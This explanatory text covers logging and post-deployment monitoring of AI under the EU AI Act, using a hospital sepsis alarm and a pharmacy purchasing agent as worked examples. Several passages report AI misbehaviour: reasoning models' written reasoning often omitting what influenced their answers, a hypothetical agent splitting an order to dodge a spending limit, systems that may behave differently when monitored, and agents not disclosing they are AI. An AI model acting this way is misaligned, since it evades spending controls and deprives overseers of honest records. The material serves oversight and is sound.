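A vendor that uses risk analysis to decide what to log won't log the events that would reveal a hazard it hasn't thought of. The draft's clause headings include "continual reassessment of events to log", which should help after the first unforeseen incident.

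CEN-CENELEC's November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 also treats risk as the main reason for logging. It requires the technical documentation to justify which events the system records, how accurate its timestamps are, and any limits due to privacy or storage. The documentation must also specify what happens if something fails, for example if the log's memory fills up. A hospital would want to know whether an alarm would then overwrite its oldest entries, stop recording or stop working.

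Accurate clocks are important because clock errors can make events appear in the wrong order. If the laboratory's clock runs ten minutes behind the ward's, a result that arrived after an alert can appear to have arrived before it. Investigators could then wrongly conclude that the model had the result and failed to use it.

The draft lists three kinds of trigger for logging: events in ordinary operation, such as software errors, unusual inputs and users' requests; automated detection of an attack, unwanted bias or drift; and human intervention. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), from a German engineering association, summarises the clauses on content and storage. Entries should contain error details, the system's response, timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. Organisations don't have to keep everything indefinitely. They decide who may read, write or delete logs,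 and may share them with outsiders only if the recipient has permission and can store and delete them securely.

### One alert at 3 a.m.

An entry for a single alert from the hospital's alarm might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 March, 03:12:40 (UTC+1) |
| System version | Model 2.1, software 5.4 |
| Input reference | Patient P-4471, data snapshot 88213 |
| Age of newest data | Vital signs 22 minutes; laboratory results 3 hours 5 minutes |
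| Score and threshold | 0.71; alerts start at 0.60 |
| Output | Alert on the ward's screen |
| User response | Nurse N-112 opened the alert at 03:19:05 |
| Override | Nurse N-112 selected "sepsis not suspected" at 03:20:10 |

An investigator can tell from this which version was running, that the score was above the threshold, and that a nurse took 6 minutes 25 seconds to open the alert. The laboratory results exceeded the intended-use statement's one-hour limit by more than two hours, so the alarm was working outside its approved conditions.

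The nurse dismissed the alert 65 seconds after opening it, although a proper check takes about ten minutes. The nurse may have clicked it away without checking, or may have just examined the patient, at 3 a.m., and had no reason to do it again. The log entry would be the same in both cases.

The log entry for a sepsis alarm doesn't show whether the patient had sepsis. Someone has to link the entry to a later diagnosis, which the hospital must do anyway to measure the alarm's performance. The entry also doesn't explain why the model gave a score of 0.71, but an engineer who has the data snapshot can rerun the same version, changing one input at a time to see what moves the score. The snapshot must be a copy of what the model received at the time. If the entry only links to the patient's live record, and a doctor corrects that record the next day, the engineer will be examining different data.

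To study the 73 patients a year whom the alarm misses, the hospital also has to log the scores that didn't trigger an alert. Suppose patients stay five days on average, so that about 100 are in hospital at once, and the alarm scores each of them every 15 minutes. That makes 9,600 entries a day, or 3.5 million a year, compared with about 1,000 a year if the hospital logs only alerts. At 2 kilobytes per entry, a year's full log takes up about 7 gigabytes, which costs almost nothing to store.

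Some researchers think entries like these leave out the most useful information. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from confusion between people and systems over who is in charge, and that logs of inputs, outputs and errors miss this confusion. It proposes that logs also record when authority passes from one party to another, when people exercise oversight, how they correct misunderstandings, and who is responsible for the final decision. For the alarm, that could mean logging whether the nurse passed the case to a doctor. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can satisfy the legal duty to log and still be useless as evidence of effective oversight if it doesn't show how the logged events relate to the question an investigator has to decide.

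The *Interaction-Trace Gap* paper illustrates its proposal with a Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that a customer could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which contradicted the airline's policy. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, and in 2024 a tribunal ordered the airline to pay compensation. An ordinary log would have shown only the same words as the screenshot. The richer log the paper proposes would also have shown whether anyone at the airline had decided that the chatbot could speak for it on refunds.

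Nurses would have to fill in some of the extra fields. If this took another minute per alert, nurses at this hospital would spend about 16 hours a year on it, which is tolerable. But they would probably also start choosing whichever option closes the form fastest, and the extra data would then not make the log more accurate.

### One order on three companies' systems

Unlike the sepsis alarm, which does one thing in one place, the pharmacy agent works through several companies' systems, so a useful log has to connect its steps. The usual method is a trace, a set of entries that share an identifier. For example, every entry for one antibiotics order carries the trace number T-9034. The agent, PH-01, acts for the chief pharmacist, with a limit of €1,000 per order.

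| Time | Action | Whose system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:01 | Reads the stock level | Hospital | 40 doses left |
| 09:00:03 | Sends the data to a language model | Model company | Model proposes ordering 200 doses |
| 09:00:09 | Checks the price | Supplier | €4.70 a dose, €940 in total |
| 09:00:11 | Checks the spending limit | Hospital | Within limit, no approval needed |
| 09:00:12 | Places the order | Supplier | No reply after 30 seconds |
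| 09:00:43 | Places the order again | Supplier | Order confirmed |

Two days later 400 doses arrive, with bills for €1,880. The hospital's trace shows that the agent sent the order twice and got one confirmation. The supplier's log shows two valid orders. Both logs are accurate, but someone has to compare them to see that the supplier received the first request and that its reply was lost.

If the supplier had also recorded T-9034, its software could have recognised and rejected the duplicate, and a clerk could match the entries in a minute. Without a shared number, the clerk has to match orders by time and size among the 120 the agent places each day. The W3C Trace Context standard lets programs pass such numbers between companies, but the receiving company has to choose to store them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that when a task crosses several organisations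 that handle personal data, they have no shared way to combine their evidence.

The trace also leaves out which version of the language model proposed 200 doses, unless the model company reports it. Even with the version, an engineer couldn't replay the decision as reliably as the alarm's score, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the hospital should store the full prompt and answer. It also has to log approvals. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a requirement from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, that logs of security-critical actions include the approver's identity, the time, the action's details and the decision. In the example, nobody approved the order, so the log should include the rule that allowed it and the person who set that rule.

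Suppliers often can't tell that they are dealing with an agent. If the agent uses the pharmacist's login, the supplier's log will attribute both orders to the pharmacist, who may have trouble proving otherwise. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that agents should carry identifiers that others can check. When researchers examined 30 prominent agents for the *2025 AI Agent Index*, most developers had not adopted the idea, and most of the agents did not, by default, disclose that they were AI to the people and websites they dealt with.

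However, if every supplier, insurer and website recorded the same identifier for an agent, companies that shared their logs could reconstruct much of what its user does. This privacy risk is minor for a hospital pharmacy but serious for a person whose agent books medical appointments. Using a new identifier for each task would still let the hospital and its supplier match their records, without letting outsiders use one number to track the agent across tasks.

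### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but logging this reasoning doesn't establish why the model gave its answer. Suppose the log shows that the model wrote "demand is rising on the surgical wards, so 200 doses are needed". The hospital still doesn't know whether rising demand was why the model chose 200.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The percentages for newer models will differ, but a hospital has no reason to assume that its model's reasoning is complete.

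Some companies also give customers only a summary of the model's account of its reasoning, so the log lacks the original account. A second model may have written the summary.

Written reasoning still has some value. If the model writes that it will split an order in two to stay under the €1,000 limit, the hospital should investigate, whether or not that sentence describes the real cause. The hospital can also test a stated reason. If the model says it ordered 200 doses because demand was rising, the hospital can run the same request 20 times with figures that show flat demand. If the model still usually orders 200 doses, rising demand was not the main cause. The record of what the agent did, such as which tools it called and with what amounts, is better evidence of what happened than anything the model wrote.

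### Who could have changed the log?

After a death, the hospital and the vendor both have a reason to want the log to look different, and one of them controls it. The British Post Office scandal, which involved no AI, shows how much can depend on who controls the records. More than 900 branch managers were convicted on the basis of shortfalls shown by Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. In 2019 the High Court found that errors in Horizon could cause such shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's data remotely without the branch knowing. The branch managers had no independent records to compare with Horizon's.

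Hashes can make changes to a log easier to detect. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. It can show that nobody has changed an entry since the software computed the hash, but not that the entry was correct to begin with or that the software recorded every event. Someone who controls the whole log can also alter an entry and compute a new hash for it. *Traccia* (2026) describes a platform that adds hashes of each input and output to an AI system's traces, along with the model's identifier. The paper states that this guarantees a faithful record of the original interaction, which is more than hashes can guarantee.

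The hospital can make it harder for the vendor to alter the log undetected by including in each entry the hash of the entry before it, so that changing one entry breaks every later link. It should also send the latest hash to its outside auditor every night, so that the vendor could rewrite at most a day's entries without detection. This takes little work and also protects the vendor if the hospital accuses it of tampering.

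### How well do developers log?

Available studies suggest that logging is common, but that developers often record what helps them fix software, which is not always what an investigator needs. *Studying Logging Practice in Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Khomh and Li, 2023) examined 110 open-source machine-learning applications and found less logging code than in traditional software. Most of the logging code in these applications covered model training or parts of the program unrelated to the model.

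Agents may be better recorded. In LangChain's late-2025 *State of Agent Engineering* survey of more than 1,300 people, 89% said their organisation had some way to observe its agents, and 62% said they could inspect individual steps and tool calls. LangChain sells a tracing tool, and its customers were probably more likely than others to answer.

*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) follows one company that installed Langfuse, an open-source tracing tool, partly to find bugs and partly to prepare for Article 12. Developers could then inspect each call to the language model. But the tool recorded only which customer organisation was using the system, not which person had checked the result. Article 12 requires logs to identify that person only for biometric identification, but without this detail a hospital might know which ward dismissed an alert and not whom to ask about it. Recording individuals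 would have meant changing how users log in, and might have raised privacy objections.

In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), legal experts assessed 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems. According to a language model's summary of their comments on Article 12, the main weakness was that the systems often failed to log the intermediate steps of a decision. A language model also wrote the excerpts, so the findings are weak evidence about real companies, but they show what lawyers look for.

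A log is useful only if someone can find and interpret it. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. Logs are also hard to interpret. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Shaokun Zhang and colleagues collected logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several AI agents worked together. Their best automated method identified the agent responsible for the failure in 53.5% of cases and the exact step where things went wrong in 14.2%. Newer models would probably do better, but the hospital should try to reconstruct a few ordinary orders from its logs before it has to reconstruct a disputed one.

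### How long to keep the entries

People can take longer than six months to discover harm and complain about it. If a patient dies in January and the family asks questions in September, a hospital that keeps logs only for the minimum period will have deleted the log entry in July. A cancer that an AI system missed on a scan may come to light three years later. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, an injured person generally has three years from learning of the damage to sue, and can do so up to ten years after the manufacturer sold the product, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. The AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, so after six months an investigator could have a full description of how the alarm should work but no record of what it did.

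If a hazardous situation could lead to irreversible harm, such as death from sepsis, CEN's May 2026 draft of EN 18229-1 would require providers to ensure logs are kept until people can identify the harm and attribute it. For most systems, this would probably mean keeping logs for years, although the draft might still change before publication.

Long retention also helps the hospital detect unequal performance. After six months, it would have log entries for only about 18 sepsis patients from the ethnic minority in the earlier example, too few for a useful estimate of the system's performance in that group.

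The main reason to delete logs early is privacy. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it. A log of every patient's scores is health data, which thieves can steal and an employer or insurer might misuse. Replacing names with codes like P-4471 helps, but anyone with the key can match the codes to names. Hashing an eight-digit patient number is little better, because a computer can try all 100 million possible numbers in seconds.

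Logs also record what staff do. An entry showing which nurse opened an alert, and the exact time, is meant to protect patients, but a manager could use it to rank nurses by speed. Nurses who suspect this may open alerts quickly and think about them less. To reduce this risk, the hospital can store staff identities separately from the log and release them only for a specific investigation.

In May 2025, after the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, a US judge ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted themselves. The newspaper argued that the conversations might contain evidence. OpenAI normally removed conversations that users deleted within 30 days, and it objected that the order broke its privacy promises. Most of the people whose conversations it kept had no connection with the dispute. The requirement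 to preserve new conversations ended that September.

European law doesn't clearly settle the conflict. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months unless data-protection law provides otherwise. The GDPR's right to erasure doesn't apply where another law requires an organisation to keep the data. If a patient asks the hospital in the third month to delete the alarm's entries, each law could be read as making an exception for the other. The hospital can probably refuse, because the GDPR's exception for legal obligations closely fits the case. After six months, it needs a different reason to keep the entries, such as a law on medical records or a likely legal claim.

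How long to keep a log depends largely on whether the data would exist without it. The hospital already keeps its patients' vital signs and laboratory results for years, and German law, for instance, requires doctors to keep treatment records for ten. Keeping the alarm's scores alongside them adds little risk for the patient and could settle a dispute about the patient's death. At the railway station, however, there would be no lasting record that someone had passed the camera if it weren't for the log, and most of the people it scans will never have a claim to bring. A hospital should therefore keep the alarm's entries for as long as the patient's record, while a station that recorded more than Article 12's minimum would need a very good reason to keep the extra images even for six months.

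## Monitoring performance after deployment

A log entry records what the sepsis alarm did for one patient. To find out whether the alarm still works, the hospital has to combine thousands of entries with later diagnoses and compare the result with the performance it approved. This is part of post-deployment monitoring, which covers any measurement of a system after it is at least partly in operation.

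The hospital needs to monitor the alarm after deployment because it can validate the alarm beforehand only on past patients. Monitoring is slow, as the hospital would need more than three months to establish that the alarm had gone from missing two in ten sepsis cases to missing three. An alarm that prevents sepsis can also look like a failing one in the hospital's figures.

### What the AI Act requires

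Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it in proportion to the technology and its risks (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 72*). The provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's technical requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, for example if another vendor's risk scores feed into the sepsis alarm. The Act defines the purpose of this monitoring as identifying any need for immediate corrective or preventive action (Future of Life Institute, *Chapter IX*).

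The provider describes all this in a monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan by February 2026. The 2026 amendments replaced this with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. A vendor of hiring software that waits for the template will have three months to write its plan and persuade customers to supply data before the first high-risk duties start. The sepsis alarm's vendor will have eleven months before its duties start. Because the guidance won't be binding, vendors can choose measures that suit their products, but an authority may find it harder to reject a weak plan.

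Medical device makers already monitor their products under device law, and they may add the AI Act's monitoring elements to their existing plans if patients get equivalent protection. Financial institutions have a similar option for high-risk systems they provide themselves, such as credit-scoring models.

According to the AI Act Service Desk, the hospital, as the deployer, must monitor the alarm "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, inform the vendor. A bank fulfils this duty by following the internal-governance rules in financial law. A deployer has further duties once it has reason to think a system is dangerous.

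The vendor therefore has the main duty to measure performance, but the hospital has the diagnoses. Article 72 mentions data that deployers "may" provide, and the Act doesn't clearly require the hospital to send the vendor a monthly list of sepsis cases, so the vendor should put that requirement in the contract. The hospital's own duty depends on the vendor's instructions. If they only require staff to report malfunctions, the hospital could arguably comply without ever calculating the alarm's sensitivity. Neither article specifies a measure, an interval or a size of decline that requires action.

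### NIST's survey of the field

Practitioners haven't agreed on these details either. For NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, collected the problems that people run into when they monitor AI. The report, also called NIST AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and on three workshops in April and May 2025. The workshops had 33 attendees from federal agencies, 26 invited outside experts, and 157 attendees at a larger meeting of NIST's AI Consortium. (The report gives a total of over 250, which doesn't match these figures.)

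It divides monitoring into six categories. The hospital measures in this table are illustrations, and the last column condenses the report's findings.

| Category | Question | What the hospital could measure | Gaps and barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of sepsis cases with an alert | Drift is hard to detect; reliable correct answers, agreed baselines and tools for comparing models are lacking; long-term tracking is laborious |
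| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Hours in which the alarm scored nobody | Logs are scattered across systems; some costs, such as staff time, are hidden |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | How often nurses dismiss alerts | Little is known about who the users are, what they intend and how their behaviour changes; usage data go unused; feedback is a burden to collect |
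| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Unauthorised attempts to change the threshold | Some systems may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Scores based on laboratory results over an hour old | Few organisations track breaches of terms of service; rules are complex and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Antibiotic use across all wards | Measures of benefit are undefined; incident logs miss diffuse harm; the effects of freely downloadable models are hard to trace |

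Other problems affect every category. Attendees said they lacked trusted standards for methods and tools, and often didn't know what to measure or what to do when they found an anomaly. Each use needs its own measures, which makes common tools harder to build. Deployers often can't see a model's training data or components, while developers can't see how customers use it. Companies have little incentive to share unflattering information, and monitoring costs money and needs experts who are hard to hire. Suppliers release new features faster than customers can work out how to monitor them.

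Attendees left basic questions open, including who should monitor, how much to automate, and when to test again. One asked whether "continuous" monitoring really means continuous.

The report is a qualitative study, so it can't establish how common or serious these problems are. The two smaller workshops were by invitation. Staff took notes instead of recording the discussions, so the quotations are near-verbatim at best. Two reviewers sorted the remarks into categories. Three language models helped draft the first set of categories, which staff revised and workshop participants commented on. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, while security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors, but the difference could also reflect who attended. The review covers papers only up to June 2025,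 so it leaves out more than a year of work on agents. A hospital can use the report as a checklist of what to consider, but will need to find methods elsewhere.

### Why a good alarm can get worse

An alarm's performance can change even if nobody changes the alarm. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift (or input drift), in which the mix of patients changes, from concept drift, in which the relation between patients' characteristics and the outcome changes.

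Suppose the alarm catches 90% of sepsis cases among previously healthy patients and 60% among cancer patients. If a third of the hospital's sepsis cases are in cancer patients, overall sensitivity is 80%. The hospital then opens a cancer centre, and the share rises to two thirds. This input drift lowers overall sensitivity to 70%, although the alarm works as well as before for each kind of patient.

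As an example of concept drift, suppose the wards start giving most patients a painkiller that also lowers fever. A temperature of 37.5°C used to be fairly reassuring, but it may now belong to a patient with a serious infection. The model still treats it as reassuring because it was trained on data from patients who didn't take the drug.

The remedy depends on which kind of drift has occurred. In the first case, the hospital could set a separate threshold for cancer patients, whereas in the second the vendor probably has to retrain the model. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that new equipment and changes in how staff record data can also cause drift. If laboratory results are arriving late, someone should fix the data feed rather than retrain the model.

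The COVID-19 pandemic changed hospitals' patients and their diseases within weeks. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis model because it was giving spurious alerts, as Finlayson and colleagues reported in 2021.

### Diagnoses that arrive late or never

The hospital can measure sensitivity only once it knows which patients had sepsis. Doctors may settle a diagnosis days after the alert, and billing codes can take weeks. Some outcomes never become known. A bank that refuses a loan doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it, so it can't check its model's prediction for that person.

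In the meantime, the hospital can track figures that don't depend on a diagnosis:

| Measure | When a change becomes visible | What could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Age of laboratory results when the model runs | The same day | A slow laboratory or a broken feed |
| Share of patients who trigger an alert | Within about a month | More sepsis, different patients or a worse model |
| Share of alerts that nurses dismiss within two minutes | Within about a month | More false alerts or tired nurses |
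| Sensitivity | After several months | Drift, an update or the effects of treatment |

The hospital expects about 81 alerts among 600 patients in 30 days. If only chance affected the count, it would fall between 65 and 97 in about 19 months out of 20. The hospital should investigate a month with 120 alerts, but the count wouldn't show whether sepsis had become more common or the alarm had become less accurate.

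Banks have monitored their models with this kind of indirect evidence for years. SR 11-7 recommended tracking how often staff override a model and how well the overrides turn out. If overrides are frequent and usually improve the result, the model probably needs revision. The hospital could examine a sample of dismissed alerts to see whether the nurses were right to dismiss them.

### How long a real decline takes to find

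Suppose the alarm's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%. The hospital wants a test that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time if nothing has changed, and detects this fall 80% of the time if it has happened. The number of confirmed sepsis cases it needs is approximately:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one. The figure 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms in a one-sided test, which looks only for a decline, and 0.842 comes from the 80% chance of detection. With p₀ = 0.8 and p₁ = 0.7:

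n = [(1.645 × 0.400 + 0.842 × 0.458) ÷ 0.1]² ≈ 109

In practice, the hospital would collect 109 cases and conclude that sensitivity had fallen if the alarm had caught 80 or fewer. The wait depends heavily on the size of the fall and on whose safety the hospital is checking:

| Sensitivity falls from 80% to | Cases needed | Time for all patients | Time for a group with a tenth of the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
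| 60% | 29 | 1 month | 10 months |
| 70% | 109 | 3.6 months | 3 years |
| 75% | 419 | 14 months | 11 years |

During those 109 days, an alarm with 70% sensitivity misses about 11 more patients than one with 80%. For a minority that makes up a tenth of patients, the test would need three years before it was likely to detect a fall of the same size. The change plan's rollback rule, which is triggered by 12 missed cases in 30 days, wouldn't help much because it is meant for sudden failures. At 70% sensitivity, it would take effect in only about one month in six.

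Testing more often doesn't solve this problem, because if the hospital runs a separate test at the 5% significance level every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Ordinary variation can also look like drift. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a COVID-19 diagnostic model whose AUC stayed at about 0.70 over 19 weeks but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 between quarters of that period.

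Statisticians use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, to check performance after every case without raising so many false alarms. In a simple version, each missed sepsis case adds 3 points to a running score and each detected case subtracts 1, but never takes it below zero. At 80% sensitivity the score tends to fall by 0.2 points per case, so it stays near zero. At 70% it tends to rise by 0.2 points per case until it crosses a limit. The hospital chooses the limit by simulation. A lower limit gives earlier warnings but more false ones.

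Vendors can shorten the wait by pooling data. Ten similar hospitals together would have 109 cases in 11 days, or 109 from the minority group in less than four months. This is a good reason for the AI Act to place the main duty on the provider. But if a slow laboratory reduces sensitivity to 70% at one of the ten, the pooled figure falls only to 79%, so each hospital still has to check its own results.

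### When success looks like failure

All these calculations assume that the alarm doesn't affect who develops sepsis, although the hospital bought it to do exactly that. Suppose 2,000 patients include 100 who will develop sepsis unless someone intervenes. The alarm flags 80 of them, and early treatment prevents half of those cases. The hospital's records will then look like this:

| | Without treatment | With treatment |
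|---|---|---|
| Patients who develop sepsis | 100 | 60 |
| Of these, flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Apparent false alerts | 190 | 230 |
| Share of alerts that seem correct | 30% | 15% |

The model is unchanged, but its measured sensitivity has fallen by 13 percentage points because the alerts for the 40 patients whose sepsis it helped prevent now count as false. The hospital would probably conclude from the test for a decline that the alarm had deteriorated. If it then switched the alarm off, it would have 40 more sepsis cases for every 2,000 patients.

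If s is the true sensitivity and e the share of flagged cases that treatment prevents, then:

measured sensitivity = s(1 − e) ÷ (1 − se)

The better the treatment works, the worse the alarm appears. If doctors prevented 90% of flagged cases, measured sensitivity would be 29%.

A real decline can also look like an improvement. Suppose true sensitivity falls to 70%, and nurses lose confidence in the alarm and stop responding to it. The alarm then no longer leads to treatment that prevents sepsis, so measured sensitivity rises from 67% to 70%, but the number of sepsis cases also rises from 60 to 100. The hospital should therefore track the total number of cases alongside sensitivity, though an outbreak or a new kind of patient could also change that total.

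### Measuring the alarm despite its effects

The hospital could correct the figures if it knew how many cases treatment had prevented, but nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment. Researchers have proposed several ways to estimate that number or do without it.

One option is to look only at patients who received standard care. These patients mostly had low scores, so their overall results are misleading. In the example, if nurses treat every flagged patient, the only sepsis cases among untreated patients are the 20 that the alarm missed, which gives a sensitivity of zero. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) instead checks calibration among the untreated, for example whether about 30% of those with a risk score of 30% develop the condition.

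This works if, among patients with the same score and other recorded characteristics, staff don't treat the sicker ones more often for reasons missing from the data. It also works if they do, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose nurses leave the healthier-looking patients untreated, so that only 20% of the untreated patients with a 30% score develop sepsis. If that later rises to 28% and the bias hasn't changed, the hospital can still conclude that the risk has risen by 8 percentage points. But the bias will change if nurses come to trust the alarm more, as they may well do with experience.

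Feng and colleagues tried the method on a calculator that predicts nausea after surgery. The method detected a decline in performance during the pandemic in a version that never changed, while a version they kept retraining stayed well calibrated.

Another option is to weight the untreated patients. If nurses treat 95% of patients with a high score, each untreated patient can be counted as 20. One unusual patient then has a large effect on the result, and if nurses treat everyone with a high score, there are no untreated patients to weight. Both problems grow as the alarm improves, because staff have more reason to follow it. Before monitoring starts, the hospital also needs to observe how its staff respond to scores.

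The choice of monitoring method makes a large difference. A second study, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023), simulated a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. It compared six monitoring procedures with a naive one that ignored treatment. The naive procedure was fastest when performance fell for all patients, but among the slowest in some other cases. Of the procedures that adjusted for treatment, the most powerful checked whether the model's predictions were overconfident in any subgroup. Its warnings are harder to interpret, because they could mean that the model was never well calibrated. Assigning treatment partly at random sped up detection only in some settings. The researchers knew when performance had changed because they simulated it, but a hospital never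 has this information.

The most direct remedy is a holdout set, a randomly chosen group of patients whose care isn't guided by the score. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes this mainly to supply unbiased data for retraining, but the hospital could also use it for monitoring by running the alarm silently for these patients. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that data from patients who received a score but no treatment are not an adequate substitute. The conditions that Feng and colleagues set out may be enough for detecting a change, but training a new model also requires accurate data on the patients whom staff usually treat.

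Collecting this data harms some patients in the holdout set. To collect 109 sepsis cases, the hospital would have to withhold alerts for about 87 patients the alarm would have flagged. If treatment prevents half of such cases, about 44 people would develop sepsis that could have been prevented. With a larger holdout set, the hospital would collect the cases sooner, but the same number of people would be harmed.

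Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that without a holdout set, everyone may receive inaccurate scores. Under their assumptions, the total cost grows with the population to the power of two thirds, so a population eight times as large has four times the cost. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) concludes that the ethics depend on the setting, and that withholding scores must not create an unacceptable risk of harm. A holdout set seems reasonable for a model that suggests follow-up appointments, but it would be very hard to defend for a sepsis alarm that prevents half of the cases it flags.

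This hospital has easier but less reliable options. If it introduces the alarm one ward at a time, it can run the alarm silently on the wards still waiting. This provides a few months of cases unaffected by the alarm, without further delaying anyone's alerts. Later, doctors can review a sample of treated patients, as they would before a retraining. At half an hour each, 50 reviews take 25 hours, and the doctors will sometimes disagree.

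### What device reports miss

The FDA collects reports of deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions connected with medical devices. Babic and colleagues linked 943 such reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a system that identifies bacteria and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. Babic and colleagues also state that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, but that is hard to reconcile with their own breakdown, in which the four largest product categories make up 82%.

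A device with many reports isn't necessarily dangerous. Its maker may be more conscientious about reporting, or more people may use it, and the database doesn't record how often people use a device. Many reports are also incomplete. The event date was missing from 32% of the AI reports, compared with 22% of reports for devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%. None of the AI reports gave the event's location. Two reports were classified as deaths, but neither report's account connected the death with the device.

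The bigger problem is that gradual decline doesn't look like a malfunction. If the sepsis alarm's sensitivity falls to 70%, it misses about 110 cases a year instead of 73. A nurse who encounters one of the 37 additional misses can't tell it from those the hospital expected, and so has nothing obvious to report.

Other studies also found few reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 devices and found adverse event reports for 36 of them. Manufacturers had recalled 40 devices 113 times, and 75% of these recalls involved software problems. A recall doesn't always remove a product from use, since the manufacturer may correct it instead.

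*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) counted 60 recalled devices out of 950. These devices had 182 recall events, 43% of them within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices that took the same regulatory route. Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to have a recall. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counted 43 recalled devices out of 903, with a median of 458 days between approval and recall. The counts differ because the studies selected devices and matched them to recalls in different ways.

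Ren and colleagues also searched safety notices from 18 European countries. Manufacturers had recalled 8 of the 16 devices that appeared in both these notices and the FDA's reports. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither source, as far as the researchers could match the names, so public reports contained no warning about roughly half of them. The most common problems among recalled devices involved how people used them, which is a reason to monitor nurses' responses as well as the model's scores.

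These figures are weak evidence of how many AI devices have deteriorated, because a low recall rate could mean either that most devices work well or that few people check them. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for post-deployment surveillance. The FDA has since asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in everyday use.

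### Monitoring in hospitals, agencies and banks

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that in 2024, 58% of hospitals in a national US sample monitored AI after putting it into use, but most of these lacked continuous drift detection. Such figures depend on how the survey worded the question. In the survey behind *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, hospitals reported what proportion of their predictive AI they had monitored, and the researchers counted those that had monitored most or all of it.

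Many US federal agencies lack the capacity to oversee algorithms, according to a researcher quoted by Rao and colleagues. This may make it hard for them to monitor their high-impact AI as the rules require. Banks have more experience, but outsiders can rarely judge their work, because US supervisors treat what they learn in examinations as confidential.

### Monitoring how people use a chatbot

A hospital that gives staff an open chatbot first has to find out what they use it for. Managers could read the conversations, but these contain patients' details and doctors' tentative thoughts, and staff who know someone is reading may switch to a chatbot on their own phones. Workshop attendees told Rao and colleagues that chatbot use on personal devices was already a problem.

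Anthropic's Clio is one attempt to analyse conversations while protecting privacy. A language model summarises each conversation without private details, and software groups similar summaries. The model then describes each group, the software removes groups with too few users, and analysts see only the remaining descriptions. The hospital might learn that 8% of conversations concern drug doses without anyone reading them. Clio recovered the known topics with 94% accuracy in a test on almost 20,000 artificial conversations (Tamkin et al., 2024), but real conversations are probably harder to sort.

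The same safeguards limit what the hospital can find. If only one doctor uses the chatbot to screen for sepsis, that use is too small to appear, although it may be the hospital's most dangerous. Rao and colleagues add that Clio can't establish what users intend and that its findings may not apply to other AI systems. A topic summary also doesn't show whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

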